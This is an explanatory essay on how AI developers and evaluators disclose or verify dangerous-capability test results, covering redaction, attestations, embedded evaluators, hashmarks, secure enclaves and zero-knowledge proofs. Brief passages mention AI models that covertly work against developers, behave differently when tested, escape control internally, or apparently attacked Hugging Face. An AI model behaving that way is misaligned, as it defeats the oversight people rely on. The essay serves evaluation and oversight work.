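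Replacing a leaked test is expensive. An essay on testing AI in biology, published by METR (2026), estimates the cost of the Virology Capabilities Test at $0.4 million and that of LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, at $2.9 million.

If test questions are private, outsiders cannot find mistakes in them or notice that a developer chose questions its model would fail. Even published multiple-choice tests contain errors, and McCaslin and colleagues note that scores on some biology benchmarks seem to have levelled off well below 100% because of mistakes in the answers. An independent biologist could review private questions in confidence, and the developer could publish a cryptographic code to prove later that it had not changed them.

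A test designer can also publish some questions and keep similar ones private. If a model gets 80% of the public questions right and only 60% of the private ones, memorisation is a likely explanation. If some questions are hazardous, the designer would have to publish only safe ones. These may be easier, which could produce the same gap without memorisation.

### What silence reveals

Redaction works less well when the decision to redact depends on what the test found. In the earlier example, the missing task name raised a reader's estimated probability of danger from 20% to about 69%. Out of 100 reports, 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 8 of the 80 harmless ones omit the name, so 18 of the 26 reports without it, or about 69%, are dangerous.

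Readers can also learn from the decision to publish details. Only 2 of the 74 reports with details are dangerous, so a reader who sees that a report includes details should lower their estimate of the probability that it is dangerous to about 3%, even before reading them.

Developers can make silence less revealing by withholding details more often when there is no dangerous capability to hide. In this table, they still withhold the details in 90% of the dangerous cases.

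| Share of harmless cases in which details are withheld | Probability of a dangerous finding, given silence | Harmless reports without details, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 8 |
| 30% | 43% | 24 |
| 50% | 31% | 40 |
| 90% | 20% | 72 |

In the last row, readers learn nothing from silence, because developers are equally likely to withhold the details whatever they find. The simplest way to achieve this is a fixed rule, such as never naming the sub-field of biology in which a model did best. All 80 harmless reports would then omit that detail, instead of only 8, and a developer with a good result could not cite the detail as proof.

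Always publishing a detail also removes the signal, but it releases the detail in all 20 dangerous cases. This rule suits information that is safe whatever the result, such as the number of participants. Always withholding suits details that would be very useful to an attacker after a bad result and that few honest readers need after a good one.

A fixed rule is hard to keep because a developer with a reassuring result will want to publish more than usual. If it does so even occasionally, readers can start drawing conclusions from its silence again. The developer should therefore announce the rule before testing begins. The tier of the Forum's starred items, by contrast, depends on the result. Disclosure would also depend on the result under some experts' proposal, mentioned earlier, for more openness about claims that a model lacks an ability. The proposal would make reassuring claims easier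 to check but silence more alarming.

The signal matters less if the developer states openly that its model has crossed a danger threshold, as the Forum's guidelines allow. Withholding the details then cannot reveal the main finding, although readers might still infer from a missing sub-field where the danger lies.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) shows how much researchers can publish about a sensitive question. It reports a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 77 beginners had access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while another 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.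 The main measure was success on three core tasks.

Only 5.2% of the group with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In one of these tasks, growing cells, 68.8% of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without it, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

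Hong and colleagues published the pass mark for each task, the models' names, the participants' backgrounds and the results for each task and step. They also released their preregistration, statistical plan and analysis code. Readers can see from these how weak the evidence for "no uplift" is. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Readers can also see that the team lowered the pass mark for producing a harmless virus to a fifth of its original level after the trial, but before learning which participants had used AI.

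The detail also lets readers check the summaries. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account of the trial, reports that the group with AI did better on 16 of 17 steps. The paper gives 21 of 22 and defines every step, so readers can count them. The discrepancy does not affect the conclusion, but nobody could have noticed it from a single total.

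Under the Forum's guidelines, the detailed methods of uplift studies should stay within trusted networks or remain private. The researchers in this trial published much of their method, even though the Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that assessed the risks and authorised publication. The trial's design probably explains why. The researchers chose low-risk materials and biologically unconnected tasks, so that completing all of them would not produce anything dangerous. They also gave participants goals without instructions, so a list of the tasks does not explain how to do them. A category such as "uplift study" seems a poor guide to hazard because the tasks can differ so much between studies.

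The breakdown by task might have helped an attacker, because it showed that the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got the details of DNA assembly wrong. This information is much less useful now that newer models have replaced the ones in the trial.

The paper's data and code statements do not list the participants' conversations with the models, or individual participants' results, as available. Privacy may be one reason, and the risk of misuse may be another, because the models ran without their safety classifiers and the conversations could show which questions got the most helpful answers.

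Without the conversations, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the models lacked the necessary knowledge or the beginners failed to get it out of them. If the beginners were the limit, the trial is less reassuring, because people may get better at using AI even if the models stay the same. One of the trial's authors acknowledged in the essay for METR that such trials might underestimate what models can do in the real world for this reason. The team could have reduced this uncertainty by having independent biologists read a random sample of conversations and publish how often the model was wrong, how often the participant ignored good advice, and how often the participant failed to ask the right question.

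Hong and colleagues do not report whether the advisory board agreed to publication before it knew the result. If a board allowed publication of reassuring trials but blocked alarming ones, the published trials would mislead readers, as the published antidepressant trials did. Public registration helps a little, as the drug regulator's list did for the antidepressant trials. A board could do more by deciding in advance which figures, such as the success rate in each group, it will release whatever the trial finds.

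## Who can see the details that the public cannot?

A developer that leaves a finding out of its public report can still show it to a government, an independent evaluator, another developer or a vetted researcher. This practice, called tiered disclosure, gives the public a summary and selected readers more detail. The best reader would know what to do with the details, feel free to criticise the developer and never leak anything, but each of these readers has some weakness.

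### Four kinds of recipient

| Recipient | What it can do with the details | Independence from the developer | Risk of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Fund defences, warn hospitals or software firms, restrict a model by law | Does not need the developer's goodwill, but may want the model for its own purposes | Many people may see the details, though the law can punish leaks |
| Independent evaluator | Repeat tests, judge the developer's reasoning, publish an opinion | Usually depends on the developer for access | Few people, but they may work with several competing developers |
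| Another developer | Look for the same weakness in its own model and fix it | A competitor, but one with similar reasons for secrecy | Probably good security, but it can exploit commercial secrets itself |
| Vetted researcher | Build defences, find mistakes in the tests | Often has no ties to the developer | Rises with each person admitted, and security varies between laboratories |

Of the groups that can see these details, only a government can order a company to act, but some parts of a government see much more than others. The UK Parliament can write the law, but White refused to give its committee the unredacted METR report. In the same letter, White praised Anthropic's work with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models and has the expertise to judge the results. Even experts may get little time to test a model. In 2025, the institute and the evaluator Apollo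 Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Developers sometimes test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as explaining that no single team can explore all the useful ways to design such tests. This kind of exchange suits a jailbreak that works on several models, but not the evidence in METR's November study, because a rival could cause the harm Anthropic says it fears even if it kept the evidence secret.

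Every additional reader adds some risk. If each of *n* readers has the same independent chance *p* of leaking a secret, then:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each reader had a hypothetical 1% chance of leaking the details, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with ten readers and 63% with a hundred. Real leaks are not independent, since one stolen password can expose a whole team's files. But risk still tends to grow with the number of readers, so a developer has reason to show the full details to a handful of people and an edited version to a larger group.

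### How METR keeps secrets

METR handles unreleased models from competing companies. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed", which only people on a particular project can see. METR says that, as of February 2026, its staff give each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and use it even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only researchers working on a model's evaluation can prompt it or read its answers.

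New staff practise answering awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses. METR's examples of easy mistakes include putting sensitive names in calendar events, which appear on screens outside meeting rooms, and betting in public prediction markets on topics staff have inside knowledge about. Staff should also avoid confirming that METR does *not* have access to something. Someone who hears enough denials can work out what METR does have access to, just as a missing detail in a model report can reveal a dangerous result.

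Outsiders have already tried to break into METR's systems. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that neither group obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. METR has an interest in reassuring the companies that trust it, though it chose to disclose the incidents when it could have kept quiet.

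These measures do less to contain what evaluators remember. Someone who has studied how one company trains its models may unintentionally carry useful knowledge to the next company, even when codenames are used.

### What an attestation should say

An attestation is a public statement by an independent party that it has seen withheld evidence, and what it concluded. Readers who cannot examine the evidence can then rely on someone who has. STREAM gives attestations a lot of weight, since a developer can omit sensitive details without losing marks if it obtains one. A careful attestation takes roughly five steps:

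1. The developer and the evaluator agree in writing what the evaluator will examine, who will pay and what the evaluator may publish.
2. The developer hands over the full report and the evidence behind it. For a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, METR received a version with five passages that the public version lacked, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.
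3. The evaluator compares the full and public versions, checks the reasoning and, if it has access to the model, runs its own tests.
4. The developer reads the evaluator's draft and asks for redactions.
5. The evaluator publishes its conclusions. It also states what it saw, what it asked for and did not get, where it disagrees with the developer, and whether its conclusions depend on anything the reader cannot see.

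A company's announcement that outside experts had reviewed its tests would be weak evidence without details of what they saw, because a reviewer who saw little would have approved many bad tests too. Suppose 70% of developers' safety claims are sound, and reviewers endorse 95% of the sound claims whether they have full access or see only a summary. Reviewers with full access endorse 20% of the unsound claims, while those who see only a summary endorse 70% of them because the summary hides their flaws. An endorsement should then raise a reader's confidence from 70% to about 92% if the reviewer had full access, but only to 76% if the reviewer saw a summary. A reader who knows only that experts reviewed the tests cannot tell which figure to use.

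Published disagreements are informative because they show that the reviewer does not approve everything. In its first review of Anthropic's February account of automated research, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes, and METR published an updated review alongside the original, with an appendix listing the differences. If METR had published only the updated review, readers would not have known what the outside review changed.

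An attestation can also leave out a question that readers care about. METR told readers what the evidence supported, but stated that it had not judged whether Anthropic's omissions from the February report were appropriate. Readers therefore could not infer that METR thought the secrecy was justified.

### Is METR independent enough?

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that this is far from enough. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant would normally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. He adds that METR has too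 few staff for the job and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time.

Gyges is right that METR cannot compel Anthropic to do anything. His comparison with accountants is also fair, since Anthropic's chief executive likened embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and those supervisors have legal powers. METR's public criticisms are some evidence that it can resist pressure. But METR has generally agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, so it has not yet faced the hardest test of its independence, which would be finding that the company should stop using or selling a valuable model.

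### Three levels of access

An evaluator's opinion is worth more if it has seen enough to notice a problem. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not explain what that means. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Jacob Charnock and his co-authors suggest three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
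|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: ask questions and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some internal data, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: examine all the internal workings and retrain the model | Comprehensive | A very large jump, or a release decision that depends on the tests |

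Charnock and his co-authors also treat time as a separate part of access. Some evaluators get no time before release, while the most generous arrangements give them more than 20 working days. Extra time lets evaluators fix faulty tests and repeat them, which reduces the chance that they miss a dangerous ability or report one that does not exist.

Deeper access is also more hazardous. An evaluator who can retrain a model and study its classifiers may learn how to defeat them, and could leak or misuse that knowledge. Charnock's team suggest accounts that expire automatically, logs of who opened which files, reading rooms on the company's premises, and software that lets evaluators study a model without getting a copy of it. They think these measures can probably control the risk, largely because other industries use them. That comparison seems reasonable for commercial secrets but is less reassuring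 for a working method of misusing a model, because one leak could do much more damage than the theft of bank accounts.

All three levels describe access to a model, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators also need to see how the company works. A model may cause harm while staff use it internally, long before the final version exists. The danger also depends on whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to a warning. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that someone is testing it. Apollo therefore wants embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with the same access as its employees.

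### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access, with roughly the same internal tools as its own risk-assessment staff. The team has six members, and Anthropic supplied equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

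A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups. Apollo Research will examine whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and METR will look for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work.

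| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like use of internal tools | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| What the company can keep out | Certain sensitive details | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions | Non-public information, and all results about internal-only models |
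| What the evaluator can disclose about the limits | Whether its findings depend significantly on redacted information | How redactions affect the conclusions | Requests for access that OpenAI refused, and how this affected the conclusions |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomed the November agreements but concluded that they fell short of the pledge. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits on Apollo's access may prevent it from determining definitively whether models would act against users.

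The narrower agreements have the advantage that readers can see their terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms before the work begins, including that OpenAI approves the staff, covers computing costs and pays no fee. Transluce will also record its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations. If the final report is vague, readers will be able to see whether OpenAI refused Transluce something important.

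### Redaction, veto and delay

Depending on the rights it holds, a developer can redact details from an evaluator's report, delay the report, or veto it.

The public loses the most information when a developer can veto the publication of a review. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews and the developer vetoes the three critical ones. The public sees seven favourable reviews and may never hear of the others. If the developer can only redact, and the evaluators can disclose that it did, the public sees all ten and learns that three are missing important evidence.

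Redaction can come close to a veto if the developer removes enough. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes terms that let Apollo publicly explain the limits on its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but it can remove confidential evidence. The rule may therefore be hard to enforce, since an unfavourable finding about a company's internal practices will usually depend on such evidence.

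The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is effectively a veto on one subject, and it could matter a great deal because a company's most capable models are often unreleased. A model that escapes control inside the company could harm outsiders, though OpenAI can argue that they have less need to know about a model they cannot use. Transluce will at least give its complete findings to the safety committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent. Committee members can question executives, but the public has to trust them to do so.

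OpenAI can also request delays. A short delay does little harm if the developer uses it to fix a flaw, but an open-ended one can become a veto, and even a few weeks may be too long if the company releases the model in the meantime.

Anthropic's terms for outside evaluators have varied between projects. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto what the embedded METR team publishes. Yet Anthropic could have vetoed the review of misalignment risk that METR published five days after the announcement. The company had also described its right to redact as narrow, but it could remove any non-public information from METR's November assessment. Both projects began before the announcement, which may explain the difference. Readers should therefore check the terms of each report rather than rely on a company's general promise.

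### What may staff tell an evaluator?

Evaluators learn a lot from talking to employees, who know which tests failed and which documents to ask for. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute at least partly about such conversations. *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (Tech Times UK, 2 October 2026) cites reports that some material may have gone to an outside safety organisation.

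A week later, OpenAI said publicly that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It called the matter a breach of trust but did not say which information or policies were involved.

The researchers gave a different account, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI systems, and the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety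 ahead of its short-term interests. All three feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals would discourage open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee may have permission to talk to an evaluator and still share something the permission does not cover, and a company may enforce a real rule more strictly against people who annoy it. Without the messages and the policies, outsiders cannot tell how serious any breach was. OpenAI could let an independent person read both in confidence and publish a conclusion, as an attestation about the dismissals.

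Whatever the reason, other employees have cause to be more careful about what they tell METR. Evaluators would then learn less from interviews, even if their formal access stayed the same.

OpenAI's November terms deal with part of this problem. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's explanation that it cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI calls its confirmation an "attestation", although OpenAI is the company being assessed. The rule helps keep employees' careless, mistaken remarks from being published, but it also lets OpenAI block accurate remarks that Apollo cannot prove another way. Apollo can still report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The terms restrict what Apollo publishes, but employees also need to know what they may say. A written list of permitted topics and a named person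 to ask about doubtful cases would probably prevent some disputes.

### Who gets the DNA screening data?

Researchers outside AI companies may also need hazardous details, and a study led by Microsoft shows one way to decide who gets them. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences. For that study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Alexanian, Bartling and colleagues used openly available AI tools to design tens of thousands of variants of 72 harmful proteins on a computer. The screening software failed to recognise many of the variants.

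Before publishing, the team told the software's makers about the flaw and helped them develop patches. The patched software caught an average of about 97% of the variants judged most likely to work. The researchers based that judgement on computer predictions and did not make any of the proteins.

The journal *Science* published the main findings, but not the data and code that would be most useful to an attacker. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva, holds this material and sorts it into tiers by hazard. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. Biosecurity experts review each request and decide whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist with a relevant project. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. IBBIS can move material to a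 less restricted tier if the danger fades, and there is a plan for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the work.

In 2012 nobody had a workable system for sharing the redacted H5N1 details. Before the paper came out, Microsoft and IBBIS set up a system for sharing its withheld details. Because of the endowment, IBBIS does not have to raise money for each request.

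The details of the Microsoft study were easier to restrict than the H5N1 details, which health laboratories in many countries might have needed quickly. By the time *Science* published the Microsoft study, the software makers already had what they needed for the repairs, so most later applicants could wait for a committee's decision. The arrangement would be harder to run if thousands of people applied during an emergency. It also depends on the experts' judgement and on approved readers keeping their promises after they have the data.

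AI developers could deposit some of their own evidence in the same way. The unpublished conversations from the trial with 153 novices would be good candidates, if participants agreed and their personal details were removed.

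## Can a claim be checked without revealing the details?

Under tiered disclosure, the public must trust whoever has seen the withheld evidence. Cryptographers have found ways to check some claims without that trust. For example, a developer can show that it has not altered a document since a certain date, or that a particular model produced a particular answer. These methods work only for claims about data and calculations, so they cannot show that a test measured the right thing or that a beginner grew cells in a laboratory.

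### Hash functions

A hash function is a calculation that turns any digital data, from one word to a whole AI model, into a short code of fixed length. A widely used one, SHA-256, gives a code of 64 characters. Its code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba and its code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so changing one letter changes the whole code. Anyone who hashes the same text gets the same code.

A computer can calculate the code from the text almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the code except by guessing. Nobody knows how to find two texts with the same SHA-256 code either, although such pairs must exist because there are more possible texts than codes.

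Websites use hash functions to check passwords without storing them, as Bricman (2023) explains in *Hashmarks*. The site keeps only a code computed from each password. When a visitor types a password, the site hashes it and compares the two codes. A thief who copies the site's files does not get the passwords.

### Committing to a hidden statement

A cryptographic commitment is a published code that fixes a hidden statement. Suppose a developer's model has scored 62% on a dangerous test, and the developer wants to keep the score secret for three months. It can commit to the score in four steps:

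1. It picks a very long random number and keeps it secret.
2. It joins the number to the statement "The model scored 62%" and hashes them together.
3. It publishes the resulting code.
4. Three months later it reveals the number and the statement, and anyone can hash them and compare the result with the published code.

Without the random number, a reader could hash "The model scored 0%", then "The model scored 1%", and so on until a code matched. That would take at most 101 attempts. A reader who also had to guess a random number of 256 binary digits would face about 10⁷⁷ possibilities for each score.

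When the developer reveals the statement, readers know that it existed when the code appeared and has not changed since. To date the code reliably, they need a copy outside the developer's control, because a company can backdate a page on its own website.

Readers do not know that the statement is true or complete. A developer can commit to a false score as easily as to a real one. It could also publish one commitment to "the model is dangerous" and another to "the model is harmless", then open only the one that suited it. A developer could avoid suspicion of this by publishing a numbered commitment for every planned test and promising to open all of them by a fixed date. Readers would then notice any commitment left unopened, just as a regulator would notice if a drug trial on its list had no reported results.

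Commitments would also help when a developer shows a document to only a few people. METR could have published a commitment to the full text of its November assessment of Anthropic. If the company later showed that text to a parliamentary committee, METR could give the members the random number so they could confirm that the text was the one METR wrote. The random number would be essential here too, because without it an outsider could uncover a single redacted figure by trying each plausible value and hashing the whole report until the code matched.

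Commitments are easy to make and already in use. Anthropic, for instance, keeps a public ledger of hashes for software flaws that it has found but not yet disclosed. Before running a test, a developer could also commit to its private test questions or to the score it would treat as alarming.

### Test questions with hashed answers

A published test about biological weapons would amount to a guide to the subject if it included the answers. Bricman proposed a test called a hashmark, which publishes the questions in plain text but the answers only as hashes. A developer puts the questions to its model, hashes each answer and looks for a match. If there is no match, the developer learns that the model's answer is wrong without seeing the right one.

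Even the organiser of the test does not need to see the answers. Several experts write questions and hash their own answers. The organiser sends each expert the other experts' questions, and they answer the ones they can and hash those answers too. The organiser keeps the questions for which enough experts' hashes match. This removes individual experts' slips, but not a mistake that they all share.

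The codes match only if the answers match character for character, so each question needs a short, standard answer, such as the name of a chemical. This requirement excludes much of what evaluators want to know, including whether a model can work out why an experiment failed.

Short answers are also easy to guess. An attacker can take a list of 10,000 chemicals, hash every name and see which code matches the published one. An ordinary computer can calculate a million SHA-256 codes a second, so the search would take about a hundredth of a second.

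A secret random number protects a commitment from guessing, but it can't protect a hashmark, because a developer checking an answer has to repeat the experts' calculation exactly and so needs the number too. Once every developer has the number, an attacker can get it as well. Bricman's scheme instead joins each answer to the text of its question before hashing. This doesn't stop an attack on a single question, since the question is public, but it prevents an attacker from hashing a list of chemical names once and using the results against every question.

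The scheme's main defence is a hash function designed to be slow. Bricman describes settings at which one core of an ordinary processor takes about a minute to compute each hash. The function also needs a lot of memory, which makes it harder to speed up with specialised chips.

| Possible answers to try | Fast hash, a million a second | Slow hash, one a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (yes or no) | Instant | 2 minutes |
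| 100 | Instant | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 10,000 | 0.01 seconds | 7 days |
| 1,000,000 | 1 second | 1.9 years |

At one minute per hash, an honest developer who hashes one answer per question would need a little over three hours for a 200-question test. An attacker has to hash every guess, but he can split the work among many processors. With 100 cores, he could test 10,000 candidates in 100 minutes, which would cost about $8 at an assumed rental price of 5 cents per core per hour. Slow hashing therefore protects an answer well only if it has a very large number of plausible alternatives.

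A capable model weakens this protection because it can put the most likely candidates first. If the right answer is among a model's best 100 guesses, an attacker can find it in less than two hours on a single core. The published hash confirms which guess is right, so the attacker gets a reliable answer even if the model is unreliable. Bricman foresaw this in 2023 but had no specific remedy. He argued that a model which finds the answer within a few attempts already has some of the knowledge, and that the scheme was only meant to make an attack require substantial resources. The first point is fair, but confirmation is still valuable to someone who cannot test the guesses in a laboratory. Models have also improved greatly since then, so the scheme looks considerably weaker now.

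Hashmarks also leave the questions visible, which creates an attention hazard. Bricman suggested hiding the important questions among many unimportant ones, but saw that this would make scores misleading. If 10% of the questions were dangerous, a model could score 90% and miss all of them, or score 10% by answering only those correctly. A developer that tests its own model can also lie about the result.

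### Double Blind Evals

When an evaluator has a secret test and a developer has a secret model, one usually has to trust the other. If the evaluator sends its questions to the developer's service, the developer could record and train on them. If the developer hands over the model's weights, it risks losing its most valuable property. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which both sides sent their secrets to a protected computer instead.

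Google DeepMind supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested it with questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and they covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

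The protected computer was a secure enclave, a machine whose processor encrypts everything in its working memory so that even the owner of the machine cannot read it. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages, and publishes certificates that let outsiders recognise a genuine signature. A double-blind test then works roughly like this:

1. One party rents the enclave. It can switch the machine off but has no other special power over it.
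2. As the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of its software and signs a report of the hashes. Each party compares them with the hashes of the software it expects. Engineers call this report an attestation, but it describes only which software is running, unlike an expert's attestation about withheld evidence.
3. Through encrypted connections, the developer uploads the weights and the evaluator uploads the questions.
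4. Each party inspects the other's code. Either can hide parts of its code if the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
5. When both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to the parties they have chosen. The parties then shut it down.

The pilot ran on an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor in Google's cloud. Trask's team put the extra computing at less than 5%, and found that legal agreements and code review were a greater obstacle than computing. The overhead may depend on how many requests the machine handles at once. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites measurements of 2.9% on an H100 handling 64 requests at once and 15.4% when it handled one at a time.

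AVERI kept the prompts and the model's answers encrypted and judged the answers itself. Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the pilot is evidence that two organisations can run such a test, but readers cannot judge from it how safe Gemini is. It was still a large advance on a 2024 trial that OpenMined, which makes the privacy software, ran with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute. That trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset.

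The privacy of the test still depended heavily on Google. The team could not easily rebuild Gemini's software from open-source parts, so AVERI knowingly accepted that some proprietary code would run without anyone outside Google inspecting it. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because the build uses Google's private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the report about the software.

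Trask and colleagues describe an enclave as secure if the cloud company and the chip maker do not collude. That is reassuring when the cloud company has no interest in the test, but in the pilot it also owned the model, and AVERI wanted to hide the questions from it. The arrangement was probably much safer than sending the questions to Google's ordinary service, but the paper's phrase "cryptographic guarantees" is too strong for this version of it. Running the next test on another company's cloud, with software that the evaluator can rebuild, would remove most of the problem.

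Using an enclave would still require trusting the chip makers, whose lowest-level software is secret. A leak of the secret keys stored in the chips would break the whole scheme. An attacker might also learn something from side channels, such as the time a calculation takes or the power it uses. And an enclave does not by itself show that the weights a developer uploads for a test are the ones it later serves to customers.

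### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a woman has a red ball and a green ball, identical except in colour, and wants to convince a colour-blind friend that they differ. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or not, and shows them to her again. She tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million, so after 20 rounds he should believe her, though he still does not know which ball is red.

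*NanoZK* (2026) gives the standard names for the three properties such a proof needs. Completeness means that an honest person can prove a true claim, and soundness means that a dishonest person has almost no chance of proving a false one. Zero knowledge means that the checker learns only that the claim is true.

For a language model, the claim is that a certain set of weights produced a certain answer. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights. When the model answers a prompt, the developer records the calculation and encodes the record so that one false step would corrupt a large part of it. The developer then reveals a few randomly chosen parts, masked so that they disclose nothing about the weights, and a checker tests whether they are consistent. The random choices must come from a hash of what the developer has already committed to, so the developer cannot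 pick convenient parts and the checker does not need to question it live.

Customers have a practical reason to want such proofs. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that a company hosting models may secretly run a cheaper model than the one it sells. According to *NanoZK*, only contracts currently deter this.

### FlashProve and its rivals

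On 2 November 2026 Anthropic announced FlashProve, a system it had built with researchers at universities including EPFL and MIT. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that the system lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from that model. A user could then detect when a company that passes requests between models has substituted a different one, or when an attacker has tampered with the answer. Anthropic also thinks such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

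The best public technical comparison comes from a competitor, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*. FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with about 400 billion parameters, and hides the weights. The largest language models in comparable work in 2024 had 13 billion parameters. A computer has checked the mathematical proof that the FlashProve protocol is sound, but the programs that implement it have only had ordinary testing.

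By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token (a word or part of a word) after a passage of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. It does not check the random choices that most chatbots make between likely words. If a provider cuts an answer short, the proof still passes for the shorter answer.

FlashProve also proves a claim about a modified version of the model. AI models normally calculate with rounded decimal numbers, and the results can vary slightly between machines. FlashProve uses a version that calculates with whole numbers, so each step has exactly one correct result. This version's top-ranked next token differed from the standard model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. To give customers exact proofs, a provider would have to serve them the whole-number version.

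Solberg's own system, Sable, covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point at which the model stopped. It is not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so Solberg recommends it for open models. Song's FlashProve-Next hides the weights. It checks the calculation that actually ran, allowing for small rounding differences, but only a random sample of the steps.

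| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the main test | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Designed to, with part of the mathematical proof unfinished |
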